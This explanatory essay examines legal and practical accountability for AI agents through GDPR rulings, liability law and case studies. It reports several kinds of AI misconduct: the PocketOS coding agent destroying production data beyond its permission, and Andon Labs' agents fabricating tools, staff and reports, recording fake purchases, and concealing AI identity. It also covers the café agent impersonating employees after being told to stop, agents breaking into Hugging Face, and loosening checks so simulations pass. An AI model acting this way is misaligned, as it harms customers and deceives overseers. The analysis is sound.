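### When a human review counts

European data protection law already addresses this problem by giving customers rights. Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making* explains that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing credit. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person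 explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person give her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

The word "solely" may let companies avoid Article 22. If one employee clicks "confirm" on each refusal, the company can argue that a human made the decision. Two court rulings have made that argument harder to make.

The first case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her. SCHUFA maintained that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have made the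 decision and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA reached the score. The same reasoning could apply inside a bank, where a court might treat an agent's recommendation as the decision if analysts nearly always follow it.

The other ruling came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them a significant part of their income. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. According to Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, the appeal court disagreed, finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" and that the decisions were therefore solely automated. WageIndicator's *April 2023* lists among the facts that the drivers had no personal contact over the closures. The ruling depended on those facts and does not bind courts elsewhere, but it shows that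 a court can examine what reviewers did rather than treat their presence as proof of a human decision.

Britain has since put the distinction into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what qualifies.

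The same Act also lets companies automate more. They may make most kinds of significant decisions about a person without any human involvement if they tell her, let her respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention when she asks for it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British bank can therefore lawfully let an agent refuse the shopkeeper on its own, as long as a person can reconsider the refusal. This arrangement satisfies the test of real power only if that person can examine the evidence and grant the loan.

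Under both the EU and British rules, a company owes the customer these extra rights only when it makes a decision without meaningful human involvement. A bank that wants to avoid appeals therefore has a reason to exaggerate what its analysts do.

### The three-year test

An analyst may have real power over a decision when it is made, but the company can still lose the ability to answer for it later. *The three-year test* (Shabad, 2026), published by the business school IMD, asks whether a senior leader, under hostile questioning and without preparation or documents, could reconstruct and defend the reasoning behind a significant decision made three years earlier. The leader has to explain the context and trade-offs from personal understanding, rather than just recite what the system did.

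Shabad argues that people can answer for a decision only if they were its authors, meaning they understood it and could have chosen differently. Automation gradually removes such people. Experienced staff stop doing their own analysis and start reviewing the system's recommendations. New staff learn to use the tools but never practise the judgement that the tools replaced, and then the experienced staff retire. The company works well in normal conditions, but when something unusual happens, nobody can explain why the company acted as it did. Even a complete log of inputs and outputs doesn't show who understood the decision or accepted responsibility for it.

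His main example is Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch became the centre of a money-laundering scandal. In 2018 the bank's chief executive resigned on the day it published its own investigation, and the bank lost nearly half its market value before regulators reached their conclusions. The Danish financial regulator found that the bank's directors and executives couldn't answer several of its questions and said they needed to investigate further.

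The example supports Shabad less well than he suggests. Handing decisions to AI did not cause the failure, and the regulator traced the leaders' inability to answer partly to poor documentation, so better records might have helped them. A ban on documents also favors people with good memories and a confident manner, and people can sincerely invent reasons for choices they no longer remember. In a fairer version of the test, the leader would read the file first and then answer questions it doesn't settle, such as which alternatives the company rejected and what evidence would have changed the decision.

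With that change, the three-year test detects a loss of knowledge that an inspection on the day would miss. A bank might have excellent reviewers in 2026 but nobody in 2029 who could say why its lending agent treats seasonal businesses as it does. Shabad advises boards to ask, for each heavily automated function, who could explain a decision at a hearing three years later, and to record what experienced people know before they leave. However, a leader can pass the test without having had any power, because someone who watched the agent closely but was never allowed to overrule it might still explain its decisions well.

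### Vagueness and cost

Critics object that conditions like these are too vague to follow and too expensive to meet. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the changes of 2026 mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU has only gained time. If the duties themselves are the problem, companies will face the same difficulty in December 2027.

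The complaint about vagueness has some force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond sufficiently to the relevant reasons, but what is sufficient and relevant depends on the setting, so two people could accept their definition and still disagree about the same lending agent. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) supports their general approach but finds an ambiguity that he thinks must be resolved before designers can make full use of it. The law has similar problems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists among Article 14's key requirements that overseers stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. An inspector can confirm that an analyst attended a course on automation bias, but can't observe whether she remembers it when she is busy.

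Defenders can reply that an inspector can check each part of the test by looking at what people do. To check information, the bank can give a second expert an old case exactly as it appeared on the analyst's screen and see whether he has enough to decide it. To check time, it can compare the analyst's logged response times with how long a careful reading takes. It can test competence with cases whose answers are known, and experiments can show whether reviewers notice errors in practice. To check authority, it can see whether analysts' past reversals of refusals lasted, or run an unannounced drill in which an analyst tries to stop the agent.

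The bank can check tracking in a similar way, by changing one fact at a time. If it adds a letter about a bereavement to a debtor's file, the collections agent should pause. If it changes only the postcode on a loan application, the lending agent's answer should normally stay the same. These checks can show that an analyst never had real power over a decision. If she had forty seconds to review a file that takes ten minutes to read, the bank fails the test under any definition of "meaningful". The checks can't settle which reasons ought to matter, or prove that an analyst who has power will use it when she should.

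The cost depends on which controls a company needs. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) set out a minimum for small and medium-sized firms, including a register of agents, a business owner and a technical owner, limited permissions, a record of actions, rules for referring cases to a person, and a way to shut the agent down. A one-page "charter" for each agent would state its purpose, what it may and may not do, and how to stop it. Most of this is cheap, although the proposal is conceptual and they have not tested it in companies. Some firms would first have to learn to tell what their AI agents did from what people did, because otherwise they can't calculate how often staff overrule an agent. Koch and Wellbrock cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly make that distinction.

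Skilled people's time costs much more than paperwork, but a firm that can't afford enough reviewers can reduce what its agents do. Koch and Wellbrock advise small firms not to start by using agents for hiring, salaries, large payments or legal commitments. They also advise having agents prepare work for a person to approve until the firm has stable results. Approval in advance is harder for a business that depends on speed. A bank that blocks suspicious card payments within milliseconds can't ask a person first, so a customer stranded at a petrol station needs to be able to reach someone who can lift the block.

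## The test of a company that can be made to pay

A customer who loses money because of an AI agent may not care which employee could have prevented the loss, as long as somebody compensates her. Under the test of ability to pay, a company has enough human accountability if the law can reach an identifiable person or organisation that owes compensation and has the money to pay it. A company fails the test if its victims have nobody to sue or cannot collect the compensation a court awards them.

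Supporters of the test see no need to find an individual decision-maker, because the law already treats a company as a person that can owe money. The company chose to use the agent and profits from it. It can usually do more than the victim to prevent harm, and it can spread the cost over its customers through prices or insurance. Once a court has made it pay, it has a reason to find out which employee, supplier or setting was at fault, and it has access to evidence that outsiders lack. The shopkeeper whose bank mistakenly refused her a loan could claim against the bank without first working out what caused the error, and no junior employee would become a moral crumple zone.

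### How the law treats an act nobody foresaw

Suppose a warehouse company lets an AI agent run its building and tells it to cut the electricity bill. After a year without trouble, the agent switches off the lights over the outside steps one winter evening, and a courier falls and breaks her wrist. Nobody at the company had foreseen that the agent would do this.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The courier would have to show that a careful company would have acted differently, for example by keeping safety lighting out of the agent's control. She has a fairly good case, because people often fall on dark steps, and courts usually require only that the kind of accident was foreseeable, not the exact events that led to it. Her case would be much weaker if the agent had hurt her in a way no reasonable person would have thought to guard against.

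Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them carefully. If a caretaker had carelessly switched off the lights, the company would owe the courier compensation however well it had supervised him. An AI agent is not an employee, and in law it can't be careless, because only a legal person can commit a wrong. A court would have to extend the rule by analogy, perhaps by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been at fault.

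Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault. Under a strict rule for AI agents, the company would owe the courier compensation for the injury its agent caused, even if the agent's act was unforeseeable. But the law applies strict liability only to particular things, such as defective products and dangerous animals, and generally not to a company's use of software. A revised EU directive, due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026, extends strict liability for defects to software. The courier would still have to prove a defect, and her claim would normally be against the software's maker, not the warehouse company.

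AI agents fit these rules badly because several parties shape what an agent does. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that the user may not have fully chosen the steps that led to the harm, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen them. Yao would apply the existing law on defects and warnings when someone used the agent purely as a tool, but separates these cases from those in which the user and the agent planned together and from cases of "autonomous drift". A company therefore has an incentive to argue that the machine acted on its own. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses this defence.

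### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada tried a similar defence over its chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the reduced fare within a week of the first purchase. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

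Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, inferred that Air Canada was treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

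Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between the fares Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The case supports the claim that a victim doesn't need to find an individual decision-maker. Moffatt won without a lawyer, even though Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal did not discuss in its ruling who wrote or approved the chatbot's answers.

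The case is weaker evidence about unforeseeable acts because the finding was one of negligence. Rivers did not say how much testing would have counted as reasonable care, so a company that could prove it had tested its system thoroughly might have a better defence. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially.

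### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Air Canada was easy to find, but some AI systems have no obvious owner. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, have developed a "canine agentic framework" that covers both cases. Lawyers had compared AI with dogs before, as Nichols did in the *William & Mary Business Law Review*. In Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock explains that the framework sorts systems by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how closely they are tied to a responsible party who can control them. Access to money, for example, makes an agent much more dangerous.

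A Pomeranian is a low-risk system with a clear owner. Weinstock puts Air Canada's chatbot in this class because it did little harm and its victim knew whom to sue. Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026) adds New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

A "pit bull" AI system is dangerous but has an owner, such as military AI or a hospital system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first. These systems need closer regulation, but a victim can still hold the owner liable.

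A "fox" is an AI system that does limited damage and has no accountable owner. Weinstock's example is an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code. This appears to be the OpenClaw incident that Nguyen and colleagues examined. Farrar includes open-source models that thousands of developers have copied and modified, because no single organisation maintains every version.

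A wolf is an agent that is both dangerous and ownerless, such as one that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets and has no identifiable person behind it. The victim bears a serious loss alone, and nobody has a financial reason to prevent the next one. People can tolerate foxes because the losses they cause are small. Medieval English communities, whose animal law inspired the framework, also tolerated foxes but set out to eliminate wolves.

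Under the ability-to-pay test, an AI system therefore has too much autonomy once it can do serious harm and no longer has an owner whom a court can reach. How long it works unsupervised does not matter in itself. A pit bull could be as capable as a wolf and act alone for as long, but the pit bull has an owner who can be held liable.

Weinstock describes two ways agents could lose their owners. Someone might give a task to an agent that delegates parts of it to other agents, through so many layers that nobody can trace the resulting harm to a person. Or someone might start an agent and forget about it, so that it keeps running after its task has ended, like a stray dog. A company that closed down while its agents kept trading from prepaid servers would leave such strays.

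One remedy is for websites to restrict AI agents that don't identify their owners. A bank could turn them away, and a shop could let them browse but not buy. Weinstock also suggests that the law may one day need to let AI systems sue and be sued, and *How to Count AIs* proposes an "A-corp", a company that AI systems run but people own.

One weakness of the framework is that "domesticated" covers both having an owner and being under control. Farrar treats the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a version of the wolf scenario. But OpenAI clearly owned the agents, so by the test of ability to pay they were a pit bull that had got loose. The framework also classes an agent as owned even if its owner has no money.

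### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent at PocketOS, a small American software company, destroyed data that other businesses depended on. PocketOS makes the software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident about thirty hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests its software, and ran into a problem with a login credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the access key it needed in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but Railway did not limit what each key could do,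 so this one could also delete live data. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The deletion also wiped the backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume. The newest copy elsewhere was three months old.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He contacted lawyers and blamed Cursor for the failure of its advertised safeguards and Railway for the unlimited key and the backups. He wrote that PocketOS would never have stored the key if it had known what the key could do.

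Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explained on the company's blog that customers who deleted something through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent had used an older interface that deleted data immediately. Railway then added the same 48-hour delay to that interface.

The rental firms could seek compensation from PocketOS, subject to their contracts, and PocketOS could then try to recover the money from Cursor, Railway or Anthropic. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote a "confession" listing the rules it had broken, but the firms could not collect anything from the agent. Their claims were worth only as much as PocketOS could pay. If Railway had not recovered the data, the customers' combined losses might have exceeded everything a small company owned.

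### The FTC chairman's view

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy could shift responsibility away from companies. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports him saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he also promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that AI companies had claimed their systems slipped out of human control, but audit trails later showed the systems doing what people had told them to do.

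Ferguson thinks the FTC should use its existing powers before Congress considers new ones. His predecessor Lina Khan, whose approach to AI he had often opposed, also wants regulators to enforce existing laws against AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). Within days of Ferguson's remarks, news outlets reported that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR.

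The comparison with a tool is less convincing for PocketOS, because nobody told the agent to delete anything and its written rules forbade it. Brinsa replies that the agent never exceeded the access it had. People granted that access, so they can be held responsible even when the agent ignores its instructions. But several companies had a part in granting it. PocketOS stored the key, Railway gave it unlimited access, and Cursor sold the agent that used it.

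As Brinsa notes, Ferguson's remarks are not law, and his record suggests a narrower position than the remarks alone. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that people could use to generate fake product reviews. He argued that the provider of a product with lawful uses is liable for a customer's misuse only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law. The developer of an AI agent could rely on similar reasoning if a company misused the agent.

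Other parts of American law depend on what a person intended. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with AI agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, covers a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. If an agent breaks into a company and no human meant it to, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) concluded in August that nobody could yet say who was liable. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October the White House preferred lawsuits to new safety rules, while experts warned that the law might not cover rogue agents.

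### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A court can order a company to pay more than it has, but the victims may then receive only part of the money, or none of it. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and lenders with a claim on the company's property usually collect before accident victims do.

Limited assets also weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose a company has £1 million, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing £50 million of harm. The expected harm is £500,000 a year, but the company can lose only its £1 million, so its expected loss is £10,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for £100,000 a year would be well worth it to society, but a company that considered only its own losses wouldn't buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It could be especially serious for AI-run companies, which may need few buildings or machines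 that a court could seize. An owner could also put each agent in a separate company with very little money.

Supporters of the test can answer that the law should require insurance, as it does for drivers. If the company had to insure against the full £50 million, the premium would be at least £500,000. An insurer that could verify the safeguard would charge far less once it was installed, so buying it would now save the company money. The insurer would also have reason to inspect the agent and to refuse cover for reckless uses. Legislators could instead require a minimum amount of capital, or make a parent company or the agent's developer pay whatever the company can't.

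Insurance only helps if insurers are willing to sell it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. A company whose policy contains such a clause might believe it is covered until the insurer rejects a claim. Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because they rely on their customers not all having accidents at once, and thousands of companies may use the same few AI models. One fault could lead to thousands of claims in the same week.

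A defender of the test could treat the exclusions as useful information. If no insurer will cover an agent for large payments at a price the company can afford, the company probably shouldn't let the agent make them. This works only if the law makes insurance compulsory, because otherwise the company can operate without it. It also requires insurers to estimate the risk, which is difficult for disasters that have never happened. American law deals with a similar difficulty in nuclear power by combining compulsory insurance with a fund that all reactor operators contribute to, but it caps the total they have to pay.

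A shared fund could help the victims of wolves too. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses money from insurers to compensate people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers, and a levy on companies that use AI agents could pay for a similar fund. This would compensate the victims, but it wouldn't make anyone explain what the agent did or give anyone a stronger reason to prevent it from happening again.

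### Payment comes after the harm

Even a wealthy, fully insured company pays only after something has gone wrong. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that liability therefore can't restrain an agent the way personal consequences restrain an employee. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make it finish by loosening an error tolerance or removing a check that shows the results are wrong. A scientist who did this would risk her career, but the agent has no such stake. DeBardeleben writes that liability arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact" unless the laboratory has built in controls beforehand.

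Nobody expects an autopilot to fear punishment either, but the law holds people and organisations responsible for it, and the prospect of paying gives them a reason to test it before anyone flies. Likewise, a company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to restrict the agent's access, keep separate backups and require a second approval for risky actions. DeBardeleben calls this argument partly right and accepts that liability can make organisations more careful. The remaining objection is that the threat of a lawsuit doesn't block any particular action. At PocketOS, a key that worked only for web addresses would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent decided.

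The disagreement is therefore about whether the threat of paying leads companies to install such controls in time. At Air Canada and Railway, the known corrections came too late for the first victims. After Moffatt complained, an Air Canada employee said the airline would update its chatbot, and Railway added its delay after the deletion. But accidents that companies prevented for fear of lawsuits don't produce court cases or news stories, so these examples can't show how often liability works.

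The threat of damages is weakest when each victim loses very little. An agent that overcharges 100,000 customers by £3 each takes £300,000, but hardly anyone will go to court over £3. A regulator or a collective lawsuit can recover the money if someone notices the pattern. Compensation is also a poor remedy for a death or the release of private medical records, because no payment can reverse the harm. Before a company uses agents that could cause such harm, a regulator would need to require controls, even if the company could afford any damages.

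## The case for companies with no human decision-makers

A restricted access key protects a company's data without anyone having to approve the agent's next step. Some developers think similar controls could protect a whole business, which would then need no human decision-makers. The clearest example is Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that opens small businesses and puts AI agents in charge of them. In *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of Y Combinator, one of its investors, the company declares that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." A human is in the loop when an agent needs that person's approval before it acts.

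This view implies its own test. A company passes if it limits what its AI agents can do and something reliably checks what they have done. The checker can be a person, an ordinary program or another AI system. A company fails if its agents could do serious damage that its limits would not prevent and its checks would not catch in time, even if a manager signs off on every decision.

### Why approval of every decision does not scale

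Technology executives often promise that there will always be humans in the loop, according to Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025). Andon Labs found this difficult even with only seven vending machines. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company said its staff could still read almost every exchange with customers, but it called checking all the agents' reasoning, commands to other software and messages to one another by hand "unsustainable". It used other AI models to look for misbehaviour.

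Human approval also costs money. Suppose an AI agent that runs a vending machine earns 50 cents on each can, and a supervisor paid $30 an hour takes two minutes to approve a sale. The approval costs $1, twice what the sale earns. The supervisor could approve a price list once a week instead, but then she would be setting a limit rather than approving each decision.

A human reviewer can make the results worse. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets two wrong. A reviewer who catches half the errors but mistakenly overturns 1% of the correct decisions prevents one error and adds about ten. This argument gets stronger as the agent improves, but it assumes that all errors do about the same harm. If one of the agent's two errors would have deleted every customer's records, preventing it could matter far more than avoiding ten wrongly refused discounts.

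Habit can also weaken human oversight. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026) describes a medical machine that stopped so often for trivial errors that operators restarted it without thinking, and one of them unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

Defenders of the test would therefore put in the effort earlier. A company can cap an agent's spending at $500 per order and $2,000 per day, so it knows the most it can lose before anyone notices. It can test the agent on difficult cases before opening and monitor it afterwards. A spending cap doesn't prevent false statements, though, because sending a misleading email costs almost nothing.

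Tshilidzi Marwala and Katia Walsh, two of the dissenters on the *MIT Sloan Management Review* panel, lend this view some support. Walsh's exception for high-stakes decisions fits the calculation, since approval is most worthwhile where a single error could be disastrous. Neither went as far as Andon Labs, and a company can recognise that an agent makes decisions while still requiring a director to answer for them.

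The test of limits and checks measures control better than it measures accountability. An AI monitor can block a payment, but if it misses one it should have blocked, somebody still has to explain to a court or a customer why the company relied on it. Defenders of the test can reply that the people who chose the limits should give that explanation. That position is close to the test of a named person, except that a company could pass the test of limits and checks without recording who chose the limits.

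### The vending machines

Andon Labs' first business was a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by an AI agent named Claudius as part of an experiment called Project Vend. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Claudius lost money and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's staff also persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a loss.

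By August 2025 the seven machines, all at AI companies or firms close to the industry, had taken in more than $14,000 from over 500 users. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs intervened regularly. One agent launched a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let him pay with the new credit. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against $40 in revenue. It cancelled the orders after someone asked whether the sale was financially viable.

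Some of the agents' false statements would have misled an investigator. One agent described in detail a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and kept to its story when an Andon Labs employee challenged it. Another, asked who made sure that prices were fair, invented a pricing team of four people and gave their names when asked. The same model also made up a monthly safety inspection report, with findings and a link. An auditor who relied on such an agent to say who was responsible for a decision would have received a plausible but fictitious list of people.

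Human approval prevented at least one loss. Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and convinced an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to complete each purchase. Human review also stopped an email in which an agent tried to license algorithms from MIT for a vending machine business. Andon Labs decided to keep a human in the loop for high-stakes actions until its models and controls could withstand such tricks.

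That is hard to reconcile with calling such safety a mirage. The company could answer that a minimum price or a proper identity check would have stopped the MacBook sale without a human. It admitted that better foresight could easily have prevented the incident, but also said that finding every security flaw before deployment is difficult. A person can recognise an absurd order that nobody thought to write a rule against.

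The agents improved in Project Vend's second phase, when Anthropic and Andon Labs used a better model, gave it tools for tracking stock and customers, and expanded to New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to The Next Web, though Anthropic still found the agents naive about contracts and impostors. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated another machine into giving away its entire stock.

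By June 2026, Lukas Petersson, chief executive of Andon Labs, was confident about AI-run vending machines. "I don't actually think humans can do much better," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). About 25 journalists at *Fortune* had just tested an agent called Vendo, which was buying supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. It also refused to shut itself down and hand control to a human, which may have been correct, since a shop shouldn't close because a customer asks it to. But Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson said that such agents handle a single task well but become overwhelmed by "a hundred things in parallel".

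### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district under an AI manager called Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and designed the brand. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and picked two full-time workers.

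Some applicants received an offer after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. According to The Next Web, Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. It said that mentioning this in a job listing would "likely deter good applicants". OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists false statements and worker surveillance among the harms.

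Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus 999 on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to work on the San Francisco shopfront. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask someone to come in.

A failed sale in June caused less damage but shows more about accountability. Two visitors from the Boston hospital Beth Israel Deaconess wanted to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The shop employee, the only person they could speak to, had no authority to take their money. The visitors then spent about two weeks emailing Luna, which sent contradictory instructions and payment links that failed, and the mugs arrived broken.

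Soon after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot. The shop was still open in December, when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) showed a tablet on the counter that identified Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2. The tablet also displayed $26,247.21, which may have been the shop's sales or its remaining money.

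### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month. The manager, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of about $21,000, while human baristas made the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. By mid-May, however, the café had spent over $16,000, some of it on setup, and sold only $5,700 worth of goods.

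*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how its AI, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona forgot old orders once they no longer fitted into the text the model could consider at one time.

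In a more serious error, Mona wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name because it predicted that officials would answer a human faster. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (a title the café's sales don't seem to support) reports that Mona did the same thing under another colleague's name after being told to stop. Someone had noticed the first false email, but the instruction didn't prevent another. A mail system that allowed Mona to sign only as itself would have been a better safeguard.

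The café was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days and that running the AI often cost at least as much as the day's revenue.

### Who answered for what

Andon Market's publicity made Luna sound fully responsible. The shop's website called it San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique" and quoted Luna as its "Owner". In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asked "the Board" for help when tools failed or the strategy was uncertain. Software cannot legally own a shop, so the legal duties stayed with Andon Labs.

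As the tenant, Andon Labs owed $270,000 in rent over three years, nearly three times Luna's starting budget. At the rate the shop was losing money by September, the remaining $60,000 would last about seven months, with roughly two years left on the lease. If the money ran out, the landlord could claim against Andon Labs. The company had also signed the lease in Stockholm, according to *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*.

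Andon Labs was also the workers' employer and guaranteed their pay. In its words, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." This mattered in August 2026, when news outlets reported that Luna had fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training, but had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote months earlier. Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

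Luna wrote the rule and recommended the dismissal, but Andon Labs raised the question and legally dismissed the worker. If the worker had challenged the dismissal, the company would have had to defend it. Petersson said the lab would have intervened if the decision had been illegal or unethical, so its reviewers had the authority to refuse. He also said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. The case is weak evidence that AI managers are ruthless, and somewhat better evidence that they can neglect a problem for months until a person points it out.

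Control of the money was also divided. Luna could choose the candles, but NBC News reported that the founders had opened its bank account and were still approving significant purchases when the shop opened. This arrangement is what Walsh's position would suggest, and it conflicts with Petersson's description of the businesses as having no human decision-makers.

Even routine management was partly human. According to Slashdot, a clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

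### What a small, sponsored experiment can show

These businesses can show that a kind of failure is possible. Mona's emails show that an agent can impersonate an employee even after being told not to, but two incidents in one café are too few to estimate how often other agents would do it. The losses are harder to interpret because many new shops lose money, and Andon Labs did not open a second boutique nearby under a human manager for comparison.

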